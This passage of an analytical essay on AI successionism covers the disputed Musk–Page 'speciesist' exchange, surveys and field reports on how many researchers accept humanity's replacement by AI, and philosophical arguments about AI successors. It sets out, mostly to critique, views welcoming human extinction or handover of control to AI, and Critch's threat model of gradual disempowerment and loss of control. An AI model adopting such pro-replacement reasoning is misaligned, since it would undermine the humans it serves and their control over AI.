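The evidence favors 2015. Tegmark gives an exact day and remembers what else he and Page talked about, including a children's book that Page ordered on the spot. The *Times* gives the same year, though possibly not independently, and *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified to a meeting in 2015. Musk's birthday is June 28, so a party on July 18 would have been three weeks late, but that is not unusual for a large celebration, and Tegmark doesn't call it a birthday party.

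Isaacson's date of 2013 could be a mistake, or it could refer to an earlier argument on the same subject, which is plausible because the two men discussed it often. But two passionate arguments at two Napa Valley birthday parties, with the same insult in both, would be quite a coincidence.

The date of the argument affects which of Musk's actions it could explain. Business Insider, citing Isaacson's book, reports that Musk tried to persuade DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis not to sell to Google, telling him that "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Google bought DeepMind in 2014. If the argument happened in 2013, it could have been Musk's reason for trying to stop the sale. If it happened in July 2015, it was too late for that, but it came shortly before OpenAI's launch at the end of the year, which Musk now says it caused. Local News Matters, following his complaint,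 places the argument before the sale. Musk's side has therefore used both dates, each of which puts the argument just before the event it is supposed to explain.

Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" The insult may well have been the last straw, as he put it on Fox, but it can't have been what first alarmed him, because he had been funding AI safety research since January 2015, six months before Tegmark's party.

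Other retellings have muddled the dates further. Slashdot's excerpt moves the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Astral Codex Ten shortened Business Insider's article and left out the sentence that gave Isaacson's date, so it places Musk's "pro-human" reply, which comes from the 2013 version, at the 2015 party.

### The remark that rests on Musk alone

The most damaging remark attributed to Page appears only in Musk's testimony. Musk said that he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?", and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". If Page said this and meant it, his view is a clear case of experiential successionism.

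Musk had told a milder story three years earlier. In the Fox exchange quoted by Futurism, he asks how to make sure humanity is okay, and Page answers with the insult. Musk does not say there that Page would accept extinction. Business Insider's *Elon Musk said he hasn't talked to his former friend Larry Page* (2023) reports that in the same interview he described Page's belief as "all consciousness should be treated equally, whether that is digital or biological". Someone can believe that without thinking it fine for one kind of mind to wipe out the other. Musk could have told millions of viewers that Page was indifferent to the end of humanity, and it would have been the most memorable line of the interview.

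In Tegmark's account, by contrast, Page says that the outcome is almost certain to be good, and Musk asks why he is so confident that digital life won't destroy everything people care about. Musk's question makes sense only if Page had predicted that it wouldn't. That prediction is about AI, whereas the remark in the testimony is a judgment about the value of human beings. Verdon's critics tend to treat these two beliefs as one.

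Isaacson's version falls between the two. Musk mentions extinction, and Page responds by asking why it would matter if machines surpassed us. Page's question is about being surpassed, which people could survive. But Musk had just raised extinction, so he could easily have taken the question as a reply to that, and ten years later he might sincerely remember Page saying that extinction would be fine. This is only a guess. Page may have said exactly what Musk testified, one night in Palo Alto when nobody else was listening.

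According to a trial report from Hong Kong's am730, *OpenAI訴訟案 馬斯克上庭作供 揭與Google創辦人反面過程*, Page made the remark about extinction in one conversation and called Musk a speciesist later, in front of other people at the 2015 party. The Indian Express quotes the two remarks as parts of a single exchange. If am730 has the order right, the witnesses Musk mentioned on Fox heard the insult but not the remark about extinction. That would explain why Tegmark doesn't mention the remark, but it would also leave Musk as the only person who could confirm it.

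### What the oath adds

Musk testified under oath for more than seven hours over three days. Lying would have been a crime, and the other side's lawyer could question him. These conditions give us reason to think that he believed what he said about Page, and they give his testimony more weight than a remark on television.

Musk testified almost eleven years after the party, and he had told the story many times by then. Even under oath, an honest witness may remember a paraphrase as a quotation after repeating it often enough. The risk of prosecution is also small when a witness describes a private conversation, because a prosecutor would have to prove both that the testimony was false and that the witness knew it was.

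The story was also useful to Musk. He had to persuade the jury that the founders meant OpenAI to be a charity, and he presented it as a response to Google, whose leader, in his telling, didn't care whether people survived. "What would be the opposite of Google?" he asked, and answered, "An open-source nonprofit." The worse Page sounded, the more natural it seemed that the founders had promised never to put profit first. Musk also had a personal grievance. He testified that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* describes him as monotone for most of his testimony and most animated when he talked about Page. His animation suggests strong feeling, which can accompany a vivid memory or an old grudge.

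OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk had sued too late, and out of "sour grapes" after losing a struggle for control of the company. He called the case "a tale of two Elons" because, he said, Musk had known early on about the plans for a for-profit arm. During a dispute over expert testimony on extinction, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

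None of these points is relevant to what Page said. OpenAI had little reason to defend him, since Sam Altman had also helped found the company out of fear of what Google might do with AI. Page was not a party to the case. So the lack of a challenge in these reports doesn't confirm Musk's account. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not have to decide what Page thought about human extinction, so the verdict doesn't count against Musk's account either.

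### Page's own words

Page has said very little in public that bears on the question. At a TED event in 2014, he told Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. "He wants to go to Mars, to back up humanity," Page said, according to Fortune. "That's a worthy goal."

These are the only words on the subject that come from Page directly, and they fit poorly with indifference to human survival, since an indifferent person would have no reason to want a backup. But Page was praising a friend's company to an audience, not making a considered statement, and he might have called the goal worthy while thinking that digital minds would be worth just as much. Musk also told Fox that Page had publicly described artificial general intelligence as the whole goal of Google, and Futurism wrote that this appeared to be true. Many people, though, want to build such a system to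 benefit humans, so having that goal isn't evidence of a view on succession.

Page does not seem to have commented publicly on the argument. Spokespeople for him and for Google did not respond when Business Insider asked about the Fox interview in April 2023. His silence is hard to interpret. Tegmark wrote about him in a widely read book in 2017, and Page might have corrected the account by now if he found it outrageous. But public figures ignore most of what people write about them, and a denial would have brought the story more attention.

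It is also unclear what Page valued in digital life. Tegmark writes that Page argued over dinner that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring, but in Isaacson's version, he defends machines on the assumption that they could be conscious. He was closer to Land, who cares about intelligence, if consciousness didn't matter to him, and closer to Faggella if it did. If the *Times* is right that he expected humans to merge with machines, he may have been hoping for something that many transhumanists would recognize as survival.

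The record supports a narrower claim with fair confidence. Page argued in front of other people, almost certainly in July 2015, that digital life was the next step in evolution and that people should welcome it and leave it free, and he called Musk a speciesist for putting humans first.

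## How many people accept replacement by AI: surveys, experiments and field reports

We can't tell how common successionism is from the cases of Sutton, Land, Verdon and Page. Page may be unusual among technology executives, or he may have said at a party what many of them privately think. A good survey could help settle this, but pollsters have mostly asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity, not whether that would be acceptable. It is hard to find published surveys that ask AI researchers or the public the second question directly, and the percentages people quote come from personal impressions.

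### Likelihood and approval

People in the AI industry call their answer to the first question p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some of them mean extinction and others include lesser disasters, so two people who give the same number may be predicting different things.

People who give the same probability of human extinction may feel differently about it. Andrew Critch puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85 percent and dreads that outcome, but someone else could give the same figure and look forward to it.

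The best-known survey of researchers comes from AI Impacts, a group that has polled the field several times since 2016. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using differently worded questions about extinction. In one version, it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

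The question's wording makes it impossible to identify successionists in the results. A researcher who expects benevolent AI systems to take over every important decision, and thinks this would be wonderful, might answer 90 percent and be indistinguishable from the most frightened respondents. Or he might answer 1 percent because he doesn't regard being well looked after as "severe disempowerment".

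Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey on other grounds and mentions the complaint that preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from the harm AI already does. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not show who objects to it.

A group at Harvard later put an adapted version of the question to people attending a public event about the risk. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come, and partly to changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI between the surveys. Any estimate of opinion based on people who attend an event has the same selection problem.

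University College London ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, asking 4,260 AI researchers, 71 percent of whom had doctorates, about AI's benefits and risks in general. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were roughly equal and 9 percent saw more risks. Their most common worries were misinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said it should.

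The most popular benefits in the survey were better access to education, easier jobs and better access to health care, all of which benefit human beings. A researcher who wants AI to develop quickly so that sick people can see a doctor is a humanist, so the 29 percent is not a count of accelerationists. The 54 percent are not necessarily at ease with whatever AI brings, either. The survey does suggest that most researchers are not gloomy about AI, but it doesn't distinguish those who expect humanity to do well from those who wouldn't much mind if it didn't.

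*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public. It asked the public whether the welfare of AI systems should be protected, and whether systems with experiences of their own would be more dangerous or behave more morally. These questions are closer to the subject, since many successionists think AI minds will matter as much as ours. But people can want to protect AI systems without wanting to be replaced by them.

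*Why They Disagree* (2025) comes closest to addressing the question, with a section on whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. Five speakers argued that superintelligent AI would solve threats such as engineered pathogens, three argued that a future shared with machines is not inherently threatening, and two argued that AI could reduce the risk of extinction by spreading life beyond Earth. Because the paper catalogs arguments rather than polling people, these counts show that people make the arguments but can't be converted into percentages of any larger group.

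### What people find bad about extinction

Psychologists have studied how bad people think human extinction would be, although not extinction followed by AI. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, surveyed about 2,500 people from the British public, the American public and British students. It adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked which of the two steps down is bigger. He thought it was the second, because the death of the last survivors would also mean the loss of all future generations.

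Most participants disagreed with him. When the middle outcome was the death of 80 percent of humanity, only 23 percent of those who read the plain version thought going from there to extinction was the bigger step. The rest may have compared only the number of deaths: with eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion.

The psychologists then changed the story, with about two hundred people reading each version:

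| What participants read | Share who thought the step to extinction was bigger |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile without killing them | 47% |
| The plain version, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| The survivors' descendants would have a very long future, better than today in every way | 77% |

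The zebra result is surprising at first, but people are used to thinking of an animal species as something that can be lost, whereas a human catastrophe makes them think of the victims. The infertility version supports this reading, because with no deaths to count, twice as many people noticed the loss of the species. Describing the future as excellent made the largest difference. People seem to care about what extinction would prevent, especially if it would have been good, but most don't think about it unless someone brings it up.

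In the plain version, 77 percent of people did not think extinction uniquely bad. This doesn't show that they would accept it, though the figure might dismay critics of successionism. These participants were comparing extinction with the death of 6.4 billion people, and the study also found that people think human extinction should be prevented.

None of the versions included AI successors, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to them. Some participants may have been sorry that *humans* would miss the excellent future, and others that nobody would enjoy it. A happy civilization of machines would not console the first group but might partly console the second. A sixth version, in which everyone dies and conscious machines enjoy the excellent future instead, would help to tell these groups apart.

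Small percentages in surveys about accepting replacement by AI are hard to interpret, because in most surveys a few percent of respondents answer carelessly or as a joke. If 4 percent of the public said they were happy for AI to replace humanity, it would be unclear how many meant it. Follow-up questions would help, particularly one asking whether "humanity" included the respondent's children.

### Where the 5 to 10 percent comes from

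People who discuss successionism online often say that 5 to 10 percent of AI developers accept the replacement of humanity. The figure probably comes from Critch, though his own range is wider. In his 2024 post *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he says he thinks that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, "feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

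With hundreds of conversations, chance alone would not make Critch's figure very uncertain. If 15 people in a random sample of 300 held the view, the true share would probably lie between about 2.5 and 7.5 percent. But Critch did not choose his colleagues at random or ask each of them the same question. He has worked on the dangers of AI since the early 2010s, so the subject comes up around him more than around most people. Some colleagues may have enjoyed shocking him, and others may have kept quiet because they knew he would be horrified. He also had to judge afterwards what they meant, and a tired engineer who says over dinner that humans don't deserve the planet may not be giving a considered opinion.

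His other estimate is a forecast about humanity as a whole. He expects that 1 to 10 percent of humans, or 80 to 800 million people, will "gradually and willfully tolerate" an economy that no longer needs people, and will gain power from it until AI replaces them too. He puts the probability of doom at 85 percent, and attributes about 50 of those percentage points to this slow process and 35 to a sudden loss of control over an AI system.

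Critch lists several motives that could make people tolerate humanity's replacement by AI, only some of which involve admiration for AI. An egoist may care about his own goals but not about what happens after he dies. A shortsighted executive may never look past the next few years, and a misanthrope may want humanity punished for harming the environment. Others, he says, would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, for an AI they have fallen in love with, or for AI systems they regard as humanity's children. Critch compares the egoist and the executive to tobacco and oil companies, which do harm without any theory about the future of life. A survey asking people whether they welcome AI as a successor would miss these two types, although in his account they may be just as dangerous.

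The number of people who accept replacement by AI depends a good deal on what we count. *The Silent Consensus*, the published version of a lecture an OpenAI employee gave at Harvard, suggests a much larger number than Critch does. The lecturer says that in the most common vision of the future among people in technology, humans give up their "primacy", their position as the main actors on Earth. Firms hand one decision after another to AI because human managers slow them down, and eventually people are like passengers in a comfortable car that they don't steer. According to the lecturer, insiders mostly whisper this or leave it unsaid, and some think it would be good while others are only resigned to it.

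The lecturer says the consensus is that the outcome is inevitable, and that a person can share this view while opposing the outcome. If so, many people could expect humans to lose control, while far fewer approve and fewer still are working to bring it about. Critch's estimate and the lecturer's would then be compatible. But the lecturer has no count either, and because people seldom state the view aloud, it is easy to attribute it to people who don't hold it.

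Some prominent insiders do reject it openly. The lecturer calls the consensus despicable. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote in 2026 that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He also asked the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. But his warning suggests he thinks some people accept a handover or soon might.

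### Who came to the symposium

Sigal Samuel, who reported on Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor" symposium in New York for Vox, concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. As evidence, she cites guests from three major AI laboratories and from think tanks that directly shape US government AI policy. The audience loudly applauded Faggella's talk.

The guests were invited, so they aren't a representative sample of the industry. Before an earlier symposium, held in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, Faggella wrote to a reporter that the event was "very much focused on posthuman transition" and not on AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". The Center for Genetics and Society reposted the reporter's account. If other guests received similar messages, people who found the idea absurd had good reason not to attend. Faggella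 said in New York that the room was probably the only one in the country where Brad Carson would be outnumbered. He was partly joking, but the remark suggests that the majority view in that room is still fringe elsewhere.

Even in that room, people disagreed about what they wanted. About two dozen of them went on to a hotel balcony for drinks, and not all called themselves successionists. Some were transhumanists and others posthumanists. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans, after which he would "take it off the leash" so that it could direct its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group of people would make it through. The AI company researcher beside Samuel went further and was content for no humans to survive.

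This variety is the most useful part of Samuel's report, because a questionnaire with one box for "AI should replace humanity" would have either grouped the biologist with the researcher or left him out, even though his plan might leave most people behind. Her report also shows that at least one person who builds AI for a living will calmly tell a journalist that he is fine with human extinction, but not how many such people there are.

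She also writes that the average person would probably find the group's answers repugnant. That is likely, but she doesn't cite a survey. Jan Kulveit similarly says that most humans want their children to inherit the future. The opponents of successionism are estimating public opinion too, and their guess is easier to believe mainly because so few people would openly say the opposite.

### Price's cheerful apocalyptics

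In 2025 the author David Price published an essay in the *Wall Street Journal* about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". He had divided AI researchers into optimists, who thought they could keep AI in line with human interests, and doomers, who wanted to stop developing it before it killed us. Then he noticed a third type, who asked "what's the big deal, anyway?"

Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarizes the essay for Futurism, but its headline goes beyond the evidence in the article. Richard Sutton told Price that there was nothing sacred about humans and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. But he put a condition on replacement, saying that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." Accepting a loss for the sake of something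 better isn't the same as hoping for it, and he said this openly to a national newspaper.

The essay's evidence about everyone else comes largely from Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley. He told Price that many AI researchers complain about people's loyalty to their own species, which they regard as a "reprehensible mind virus" that leads people to favor humans when they should get out of the way. Lanier knows the industry well, but he is summarizing the views of people he disagrees with, and "mind virus" may be his phrase or theirs. He also makes a more limited claim than the headline does about how many people hold this belief. He says they are few but occupy "stations of great influence".

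If Lanier is right about influence, we would not learn very much from the percentage of people who accept replacement by AI. One founder who decides how a laboratory trains its AI matters more than a hundred engineers who have no say. A podcast guest whose interview Qureshi summarizes makes the same point about Silicon Valley, arguing that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect decisions for the whole of civilization. She is troubled that prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control.

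She also writes that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that people gain status by building something disruptive and boasting that it will replace all human labor. Some people there who fear AI will therefore hide it, and some who say they are relaxed about the end of humanity may be showing off. Critch, Samuel and Lanier all relied on what people told them in the company of others. An anonymous survey would reduce this social pressure, which is another reason to run one.

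### A comforting belief

Kulveit, an AI researcher, has tried to explain why successionism spreads but doesn't claim to know how far it has spread. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideas as competing for space in people's minds, and suggests that some succeed because they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.

Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, yet they are making it more capable and think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds other sources of distress, such as grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, the wish not to be on the wrong side of history, and the long experience that technology makes life better. Successionism can relieve all of this at once because it lets believers see themselves as heroes, with history on their side and a good future ahead.

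Kulveit doesn't think anyone designed successionism for this purpose. People combine existing ideas and repeat the combinations that feel better. Guilt about the environment can become the thought that humans deserve to go, and opposition to racism can become opposition to prejudice against machines. He suspects that chatbots now spread milder versions too, by talking about partnership and cosmic evolution. He concedes that people more often get the same relief in other ways, such as by deciding that the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

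If his explanation is right, the discomfort should be greatest among people who are close to the most advanced AI, and it should grow as more powerful systems approach. Successionism should therefore be more common in laboratories than elsewhere, and more common each year. Checking this requires measurements of how many people hold the view. The University College London survey has one suggestive result: researchers who thought human-level general AI inevitable were also more likely to want fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Kulveit would expect this, because he thinks people find good in what they can't avoid. But someone who believes that AI will become very capable also has an ordinary reason to expect larger benefits from it, and most of those researchers may never have thought about successors.

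A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. He called it bad form to explain an opponent's beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and suggested that the essay was a new weapon for the safety side. Another reader disagreed strongly, arguing that people in the industry who want to replace the human race are a danger to it. They may be, but that doesn't explain why they hold that belief. Kulveit accepted part of the criticism, saying he had "somewhat overlapping concerns" about how belief in doom spreads and had notes for a post about it.

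The comparison is only partly right. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone, and that few others have noticed, can also feel like a hero on the right side of history. He may gain friends, a career and the feeling of knowing an important secret. But he doesn't get the third comfort, believing that the future will be good, and many people who fear AI say that the belief makes them miserable. So the wish to matter could explain either view, but relief from distress explains successionism better than it explains fear of AI.

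Neither explanation shows whether the belief is true. People sometimes take comfort in true beliefs, and Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, although he thinks it is false. Interviewing young researchers before they join an AI company and again a few years later could test his account. If the work creates the need for comfort, more of them should approve of replacement in the second interview. If they already approved before joining, the companies may attract people who hold that view.

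## Philosophical arguments for and against accepting AI successors

The case for AI successors needs an answer on its merits, even if successionism comforts its believers. Its defenders argue that what a mind is made of does not matter, that AI could live better than we do, and that AI would be our offspring. Some add that we know too little about what is valuable to insist on keeping the future for ourselves. People who accept one of these arguments often come to accept the others, but each needs a different reply.

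### Substrate and speciesism

If engineers built a silicon mind that felt pain as sharply as a person does, hurting it for fun would still be wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer makes a similar argument about animals. He thinks that how we treat a creature should depend on its own characteristics, such as whether it can suffer, and that favoring our own species is a prejudice like racism. Larry Page's reported complaint about Elon Musk extends this idea to machines.

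Nobody knows whether a machine can feel anything, but the philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that one could. As far as neuroscientists can tell, interactions between neurons control everything we do. If artificial parts can do the work of neurons, someone could build a creature from them that acts just as we do. Shiller admits that this creature might have no experiences, but he thinks we would be under considerable pressure to believe that it did.

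Even if AI systems have the same moral weight as humans, it does not follow that they may replace anyone. Two people have equal moral weight, and neither may take the other's house. Equal weight would protect humans from AI systems as well as AI systems from humans. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) say that developers must avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. They think that doing both would be extremely hard, but they do not suggest that the second duty cancels the first.

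Giving human and AI interests equal weight could still leave people with very little land or influence, even if nobody died. If ten billion people shared the solar system with a trillion conscious AI systems, and a planner counted every mind's interests equally, human interests would make up about 1 percent of the total. Anyone who thinks humans should keep more than that needs a reason to favor humans.

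The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended favoring humans in *The Human Prejudice*. He denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which human beings rank high or low. People who favor humans therefore don't have to claim that humans matter more in the scheme of things. They can say that humans matter more *to us*, as we would expect, since we are the ones having the discussion.

Critics ask for a further reason to favor humans, as they would ask a racist for a reason to favor one race. Williams replied that racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "It's a human being" is a reason on its own. Rescuers who hear that there are human beings in a burning building don't ask how clever the occupants are, and they don't need a further fact to explain why they go in. Singer would put self-awareness and rationality in place of humanity,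 but Williams asked why those features should count. If they count because we value them, humanity counts for the same reason. If they count absolutely, the argument again relies on the cosmic point of view.

Williams's last example, about aliens, is the closest to AI. Benevolent and reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They find that human self-assertion causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some people join them on principle and others resist. Then the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. The collaborators may not like this, but they have treated every earlier objection as a prejudice, and they can't be sure that their reluctance to die out isn't another. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

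The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who thinks we have duties to posthumans, objects that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no justification for it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that for many of us concern for humanity is at least as basic as anything we could use to justify it. This does not fully answer the objection, because a racist whose prejudice was that basic would still be wrong. Savulescu also points out that people can care about rationality and suffering without believing in a cosmic order. Grau agrees that people can value rationality this way, but says that such values have no firmer foundation than an attachment to humanity does.

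Williams shows that loyalty to our species is an intelligible attitude and that its opponents have no neutral standpoint from which to judge it. He doesn't establish the limits of that loyalty, and he knew that group loyalty has often come with lies and violence. His argument is most convincing when used in defense. A small nation may resist absorption without proving that it is better than its neighbors, but its loyalty gives it no right to mistreat them. Grau, who finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling, likewise says that being human can matter morally without always mattering most. AI systems might one day feel the same loyalty to their own kind, and Williams's argument gives no reason to think they would be mistaken.

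### Better lives

Shiller's main argument is that AI could be better off than we are, and that this gives us a reason to make way for it. The argument doesn't depend on whether we treat AI as an equal. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important trait of natural minds, including consciousness and the ability to love. He also assumes that we could leave out our worst features, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. Evolution gave us these because they helped our ancestors survive, not because they made anyone happy.

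Shiller adds the principle that if a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist. Land, energy and materials are limited, so we can't use the same resources for both human lives and better artificial ones. He concludes that once such artificial lives are possible and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

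The clause about who will exist deals with a well-known puzzle. Suppose we burn a lot of fuel and leave a hot, poor world to the people of 2200. Our choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so those people would not have been born if we had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, our choice has not made any of them worse off, yet most people think we did wrong. Shiller says the wrong can only be that we chose a less happy future over a happier one. If that is a reason not to harm the future, he thinks it must also be a reason to improve it.

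He proposes that humanity shrink from one generation to the next, without force or suicide and without barring anyone from having children. The last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" but doesn't claim that we have a strict duty to do it. He also accepts that a reader who cannot believe the conclusion may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

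Shiller considers three objections. The first is that our imperfections give life depth. He replies that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery. The second is that medicine could improve us instead. He thinks it will probably be easier to create new beings than to repair human bodies, which weren't designed for repair, and improved humans would still need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, and that a token number of humans in small communities would be enough to preserve the species.

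These are good answers, but Shiller's principle about the future is open to doubt. A person could believe that we owe future generations good lives without owing them the best lives anyone could design. Shiller says that those who reject his principle may have to hold that we owe the future very little, which he calls an extreme view. But someone who believes we owe people good lives thinks we owe them quite a lot. He also argues that we must give some weight to benefits, because almost every policy does some harm in the long run and we need to weigh the good against it. That is true, but benefits need much less weight to justify building a railway than to justify extinction.

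Voluntary extinction is also harder to achieve than Shiller suggests. If 99 percent of people stopped having children, but the remaining 1 percent, about 80 million, had four per couple, their numbers would double each generation and reach about ten billion after seven generations. Extinction without force requires nearly everyone to agree, including the people who most want children. Even the token communities would need someone to stop them from growing. Shiller's argument may give individuals a reason to have artificial children instead of human ones, but it can't lead to the extinction he proposes unless people lose the freedom that makes his proposal gentle.

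### Potentia and the plastic forest

Daniel Faggella bases his case for a worthy successor on "potentia" rather than happiness. Potentia is his word for roughly the whole range of powers that let living things persist and grow, from flight to language, and he thinks AI could extend that range enormously. He regards human love and happiness as slight compared with what is ultimately possible. He calls the hope that humans will always be in charge an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". Richard Sutton, in his stages of the universe, and Guillaume Verdon, in his physics, give similar accounts in which humanity matters mostly for what comes after it.

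L Rudolf L answers with a story about a forest. A man walking in the woods meets a stranger who offers to replace the woods with plastic plants and drones. The man says he likes real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The stranger promises plastic plants that do more of all these things, and accuses him of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants". Rudolf thinks something has clearly gone wrong. Nobody can list everything that is good about a forest, let alone about love, so an AI that increased everything on the list might lose whatever we had left off it.

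Several readers thought that Rudolf had assumed what he needed to prove. One, who also rejects successionism, said that the essay kept pointing at ideas and asserting that they were wrong, and that the stranger in the forest was clearly right. Another said that a plastic forest is worse only because Rudolf made it so, and imagined a better one with fireflies but no mosquitoes, and wolves that never attack anyone. Its trees would be as tall as redwoods and have natural handholds, and some would grow peaches. The reader added that loggers have felled 96 percent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, so the forests people want to protect are often poor remnants of earlier ones.

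The criticism is mostly fair. The two sides disagree about whether the successor is a bad copy of us, and the word "plastic" assumes that it is. The story still gives a reason to be cautious about permanent changes justified by a short list of benefits. But the reader's forest also has a weakness as a model for replacing humanity. The handholds and the missing mosquitoes are improvements for human visitors, who can compare the new forest with the old one and complain. Replacing humanity with AI would remove the people who could make that comparison.

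Rudolf also objects to people who treat a scientific term, such as complexity, as the measure of value and declare that the universe should contain as much of it as possible. The standard mathematical definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. A random string almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The most complex possible universe would therefore look like static on a television.

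Other scientific measures are no better as goals. Entropy is greatest when matter has spread out into a thin gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is greatest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. Rudolf suspects that "intelligence" avoids the same objection only because nobody can define it well enough to see what its maximum would look like, and that Faggella avoids it by coining a new term.

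The examples work against anyone who wants to maximize one quantity forever, but they apply equally to measures a humanist might choose. Maximizing the number of living humans would fill the planet with people on the edge of starvation. The problem is therefore with maximizing rather than with AI, and a successionist can decline to maximize anything. One reader imagined a man in the future who knows an AI to be more compassionate and poetic than himself, and who prefers to leave it as his descendant instead of having children. He can make that choice without a formula, but only for himself, while a decision about who controls the future affects everyone.

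Another reader thought that Rudolf had misunderstood potentia, which this reader took to mean life becoming richer and more complex in ways that respect individual people. For this reader, the important question is what kind of process should shape the future, not whether humans or machines should. This version is more attractive, and many humanists could accept it, but it is no longer a reason to hand the future over to machines. Potentia can support replacement only if, by its standard, some future without humans is better than every future with them, and Faggella would then have to explain how he compares the two.

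Rudolf tests Faggella's values on a smaller subject, AI partners. In an essay, Faggella hoped that men would use virtual lovers as motivation to focus and work harder. This hope may reflect Faggella more than potentia. Still, anyone who ranks everything by the future powers it leads to will struggle to explain why love is worth having when it makes nobody more productive.

In the end, Rudolf relies on something close to Williams's loyalty. He says people may have goals without justifying them, and may defend their part of the universe without proving they deserve it. A reader replied that the founders of AI companies could say the same about their goals, and so could an AI that wanted everything. The permission has to stop where using it would kill other people or deny them a say. With that limit, people may still defend themselves against a successor that claims to be better, but they may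 not take whatever they like from AI systems that can suffer.

### Kinship

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI systems will be our descendants, and that most people who fear them do so because they are different. Our ancestors would be shocked by how we live and what we believe. Our biological descendants will probably shock us too, eventually, but few people conclude that we should prevent them from existing or fix their values in advance. Hanson sees AI as the same kind of change happening faster. Because AI systems will come out of our civilization and inherit much of its culture, he thinks that people who accept strange grandchildren but reject strange machines do so out of partiality rather than foresight.

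Genetics supports his view more than one might expect. A child inherits half of a parent's DNA, and that share halves on average with each further generation, so a descendant ten generations later has less than a thousandth of it. If people feel attached to humans living ten thousand years from now, their own genes can't be the reason. One of Rudolf's readers said that he felt no closer to those humans than to a civilization of posthuman AI. When another reader asked him whether he would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and a robot, he answered that he did not plan to have children because he would rather spend his time on other things, including robots.

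But people usually care about the distant future through their children. They love their children, expect them to love their own, and hope that this will continue. Each generation passes the world on to people it has brought up. An AI could join that chain if someone raised it and loved it, and perhaps some people will. Most people, though, would be handing the world to something a company had trained, and they would have no more reason to call it their child than any of the company's other products.

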